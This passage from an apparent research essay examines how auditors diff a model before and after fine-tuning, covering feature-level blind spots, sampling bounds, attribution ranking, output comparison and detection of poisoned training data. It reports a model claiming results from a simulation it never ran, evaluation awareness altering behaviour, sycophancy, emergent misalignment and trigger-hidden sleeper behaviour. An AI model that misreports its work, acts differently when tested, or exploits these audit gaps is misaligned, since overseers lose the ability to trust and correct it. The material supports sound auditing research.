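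Some later white-box audits do not compare models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that turns a single activation into a written explanation. In one case, the model reported results from a simulation it had never run, and the explanations indicated that its activations represented this. The activations all came from one early snapshot, so they show what that snapshot represented but not what post-training changed.

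Anthropic reported that evaluation awareness appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The 43% comes from a judge model's rating of internal readouts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Steering experiments like those on Sonnet 4.5 would help to supply one.

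### Why a confirmed shortlist can be incomplete

Steering with the top-ranked features removes false positives, but it cannot recover features left off the list. Suppose fine-tuning changed the causal roles of 150 features in a dictionary of 10,000. The coefficients changed a lot for 50 of them, and only the readout changed for the other 100. An auditor shortlists the 100 features whose coefficients changed most, which include those 50 and another 50 whose causal roles did not change. Steering eliminates the unchanged ones, so every feature in the final report is a real finding. But the audit has missed the 100 features where only the readout changed, and the auditor can't tell this from the results.

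The feature in the two-coordinate toy example would come last in such a ranking because its coefficient didn't change. Crosscoders, including the Delta-Crosscoder, would miss it too.

Averaging over tokens can hide changes in firing as well. If a feature's coefficient rises by 10 on one token in a thousand, its average rises by only 0.01. A formatting feature whose coefficient rises by 0.1 on every token ranks higher, even if the rare token is the one that determines whether the model deletes a file.

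Auditors also need to look at features that became weaker. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad advice, which made the model misbehave in many ways beyond giving bad advice. Some of the features that weakened most represented helpful assistant personas, and interventions linked them causally to good behaviour.

The usual three steps therefore support some audit claims much better than others:

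| Claim | Does the usual diff support it? |
|---|---|
| "This feature fires more strongly on these prompts than before." | Yes, if the dictionary fits both models |
| "This feature drives the new behaviour." | Yes, if steering changes the behaviour more than random features do |
| "This feature is why the behaviour changed." | Only if returning it to its old strength also undoes the change |
| "No deception feature is among those that changed most." | Yes, for this dictionary, ranking and set of prompts |
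| "Nothing else changed." | No |

In Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 audit, the diff revealed no features related to deception or secrecy, but the researchers called their experiments "far from airtight" and did not treat the absence as conclusive.

### A fuller procedure

To say anything about the features that seem unchanged, an auditor has to test some of them. A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Compare every feature's direction, firing pattern and strength in the two models. The layer error combines all three cheaply. Features that differ go on the usual shortlist, and the others count provisionally as shared.
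2. Draw a random sample of the shared features. Ablate and steer each one in both models, on the same prompts and at several strengths, and compare the effects prompt by prompt.
3. If a feature's effects differ, run each model's later layers on both models' activations, as in the four-cell test.
4. Put unrelated pairs of features through the same tests. If many of them pass, the tests are too lenient. The pairs should fire on some of the same tokens, because features that never fire together fail too easily.
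5. Repeat everything on a control in which nothing important changed, such as the base model and a copy fine-tuned on harmless text. The failures there give the baseline rate.

Jiralerspong and Bricken came close to the second step. They sampled 500 shared latents from each of two crosscoders for Llama and Qwen, kept those that were interpretable and had a clear steering effect, and rated how similarly each one steered the two models. But they did this to compare two crosscoder designs, whose shared latents scored almost the same, and did not use the sample to estimate how many shared latents behave differently in the two models.

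The procedure is practical for a sample of features. The four-cell test needs six runs of the later layers for each feature on each prompt, so testing 300 features on 100 prompts takes 180,000 runs. Testing all 10,000 features in a dictionary on the same prompts would take 6 million.

### How much a sample can rule out

Suppose a share $p$ of the shared features changed. The chance that a random sample of $n$ features contains none of them is about $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

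$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an auditor tests 300 features and finds no change in any of them, the upper bound on the share of changed features is about 1%. A dictionary of 10,000 features could still contain about 100 that changed.

| Features tested, none changed | Upper bound | Out of 10,000 features | Out of 2 million features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 500 | 100,000 |
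| 300 | 1% | 100 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 2,000 |

The last column is realistic, since OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4o has 2 million latents.

Finding no changes in a sample of 300 features is good evidence against widespread changes in how later layers use shared features, but very weak evidence against a small, dangerous change. If only one of 10,000 features changed, the sample has a 3% chance of including it. That one change could still matter, because a single direction can largely control a behaviour such as refusal. The auditor can reduce the risk of missing it by testing every feature that seems related to deception, refusal or concealment, and sampling only from the others.

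The bound also assumes that the tests always detect a change. If they detect only 80% of changes, the bound rises from 1% to 1.25%, or 125 features in 10,000. Features that never fire on the test prompts pass automatically, because ablating them does nothing in either model. They should not count towards the 300 unless the auditor finds prompts on which they fire.

Some pairs will fail, and the auditor must compare the failure rate with the control's. Suppose 15 of 300 pairs fail between the base and fine-tuned models, and 6 of 300 fail in the no-change control. The best estimate is that fine-tuning changed 3% of the shared features, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 5.9%, or from 10 to 590 features in a dictionary of 10,000. With a sample of this size, an auditor can establish that some features changed but can't estimate precisely how many.

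### Choosing latents by attribution

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, recognised that OpenAI's own earlier diffing method could miss the latents that matter most for a behaviour. That method was to shortlist the latents whose activations differed most between two models and then steer with each.

Their alternative uses one model and a behaviour that it shows only some of the time. They sample two completions of the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without. Let $h_t$ be the activation at prompt token $t$, $\bar h$ the average activation over many prompts, and $g_t$ the gradient of the model's loss on a completion. If the experimenter sets the activation's component along latent $i$'s direction $d_i$ to its average value, the loss rises by approximately

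$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((h_t - \bar h)\cdot d_i\big).$$

A latent's $\delta$ for a completion is large only if the latent's direction is unusually active on the prompt and the later layers use it to make that completion more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average $\delta$ over the prompt's tokens for the completion with the behaviour, subtract the same average for the completion without it, and rank the latents by the result.

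Attribution was tested on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, with 35 pairs of completions, and on a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately, with 148 pairs. In both cases, the top 100 latents by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by activation difference, and their average effect was larger. The same latent came first in both cases. It represents provocative, extreme language, and steering with it increased misaligned behaviour by 53% and inappropriate validation by 40%.

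Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that this result is unsurprising, because attribution selects for the kind of effect that steering then measures. The method also needs examples of the behaviour, so it can explain a known problem but not reveal an unsuspected one. It relies on the same gradient approximation that sometimes got even the sign wrong in McCann's experiments.

An auditor could still fix the blind spot in the usual ranking by computing attribution in both models. In the toy example, the activation is $(2, 5)$ and the feature's direction is $(1, 0)$. The logit's gradient is $(0, 1)$ in the base model and $(3, 1)$ in the fine-tuned one. With a baseline of zero, the feature's attribution is $0 \times 2 = 0$ in the base model and $3 \times 2 = 6$ in the fine-tuned model. Ranking by the change in attribution would put this feature near the top.

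An auditor could do this without naming a behaviour. The output could be the difference between the two models' preferred tokens at the point where they first disagree, as in Zhou's test. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not try this comparison, but it would add little work to the first step of the fuller procedure.

### Comparing the two models' outputs

Another way to avoid matching features is to compare what the models write. Logit diff amplification does this by exaggerating whatever changed. It samples tokens from the logits

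$$\ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}}),$$

where a larger $\alpha$ gives a larger exaggeration. When Anthropic amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the resulting model recognised tests more often and earlier in its replies. It was also blunter, which the researchers attributed to training against sycophancy.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) describe a more systematic method in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They group similar prompts and collect both models' replies. One language model takes about 20 pairs of replies from a group and proposes a description of how they differ. Another then scores new replies against that description without being told which model wrote them. A statistical correction keeps the expected share of false findings at or below 5%.

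To test the method, Pope and colleagues gave a Gemini model an extra instruction to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. The method identified the persona in every run, even though it used only prompts about other personas. The test was fairly easy because a standing instruction can affect almost every reply.

They also compared Llama-3.1-8B with its version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the same kind of pair as in the backtracking experiment. On one set of prompts, 108 of 135 proposed differences passed validation, with an average AUC of 0.74. The AUC is the chance that a random reply from one model scores higher than a random reply from the other, so a description with an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and one with an AUC of 1 separates the models perfectly. For a model with edited factual knowledge, a narrower change, only about 41 of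 135 passed, with an average AUC of 0.63.

Comparing the models' outputs can catch a change in a feature's firing, contribution or readout if the change affects the replies. It does not show which of these changed or which feature was responsible. It also depends on the prompts, since a model that misbehaves only after a secret trigger will look normal if no prompt contains the trigger.

### Detecting contaminated training data

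Sometimes an auditor only needs to know whether somebody mixed harmful examples into the fine-tuning data. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) tries to detect this from activations. For each of 10 to 30 prompts, the method subtracts the base model's activation at the last token from the fine-tuned model's. It passes the difference through an SAE trained on the base model, removes features associated with style, and uses the squared length of what remains as the prompt's score. The auditor compares these scores with those of a model fine-tuned on clean data.

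The scores perfectly separated contaminated from clean versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B fine-tuned on medical advice, even when only 1% of the examples were harmful. Amplifying the logit difference revealed nothing until 7.5% were harmful. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens did not trigger the detector. A harder control would add harmless but unusual medical answers, which could shift the activations on the same medical prompts.

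Results for other models were more mixed. Three of the four models tested, all with about 2 billion parameters or fewer, had an AUC of at least 0.95 at 5% contamination. Under Parekh's formula, the lowest detectable share is about 0.3% for Qwen but 4.5% for SmolLM2-1.7B.

The advantage over output tests may also be smaller than it looks. Parekh measured harmful outputs on 30 prompts. Even if all 30 replies are harmless, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful replies is about 10%, so the test could easily miss a rare behaviour. Simply measuring how far the two models' next-token probabilities diverged flagged individual harmful prompts as well as CANARY did, with an AUC of 0.96 for both.

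The greatest practical obstacle is getting a clean reference model, one with the same starting point and similar training on data known to be harmless. An outside auditor will rarely have one. The auditor also can't identify a changed causal role from a high score. Parekh partly addresses this by suppressing a few features specific to the contamination, which reduced harmful replies from 70% to 10%.

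### The case for geometric diffing

Geometric comparison is still useful despite its blind spots, mainly because the auditor doesn't have to know what to look for. A diff can reveal a feature nobody had thought to test, while attribution requires examples of a behaviour and output comparison requires prompts that elicit it. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that a diff could have flagged the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before release. Nobody ran that test, but diffs have found other real changes, including the features for fake content in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the features behind the planted behaviour in Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' sleeper agent.

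A model diff can also cover every feature, while interventions are practical only for a shortlist or a sample. Interpreting the results is the harder part. Anthropic warns that one diff can surface thousands of features, and that the method is not a "silver bullet".

An auditor who compares several layers will also miss fewer changes in readouts. Suppose layer 20 begins to use a feature from layer 15 differently. A diff at layer 15 won't show this, but the activations after layer 20 will usually change, and a diff there can detect that. The diff will show which later features changed, so the auditor still has to trace them back to the feature whose use changed. The Sonnet 4.5 audit used one SAE at the middle layer, so it could not detect a change confined to the second half of the model.
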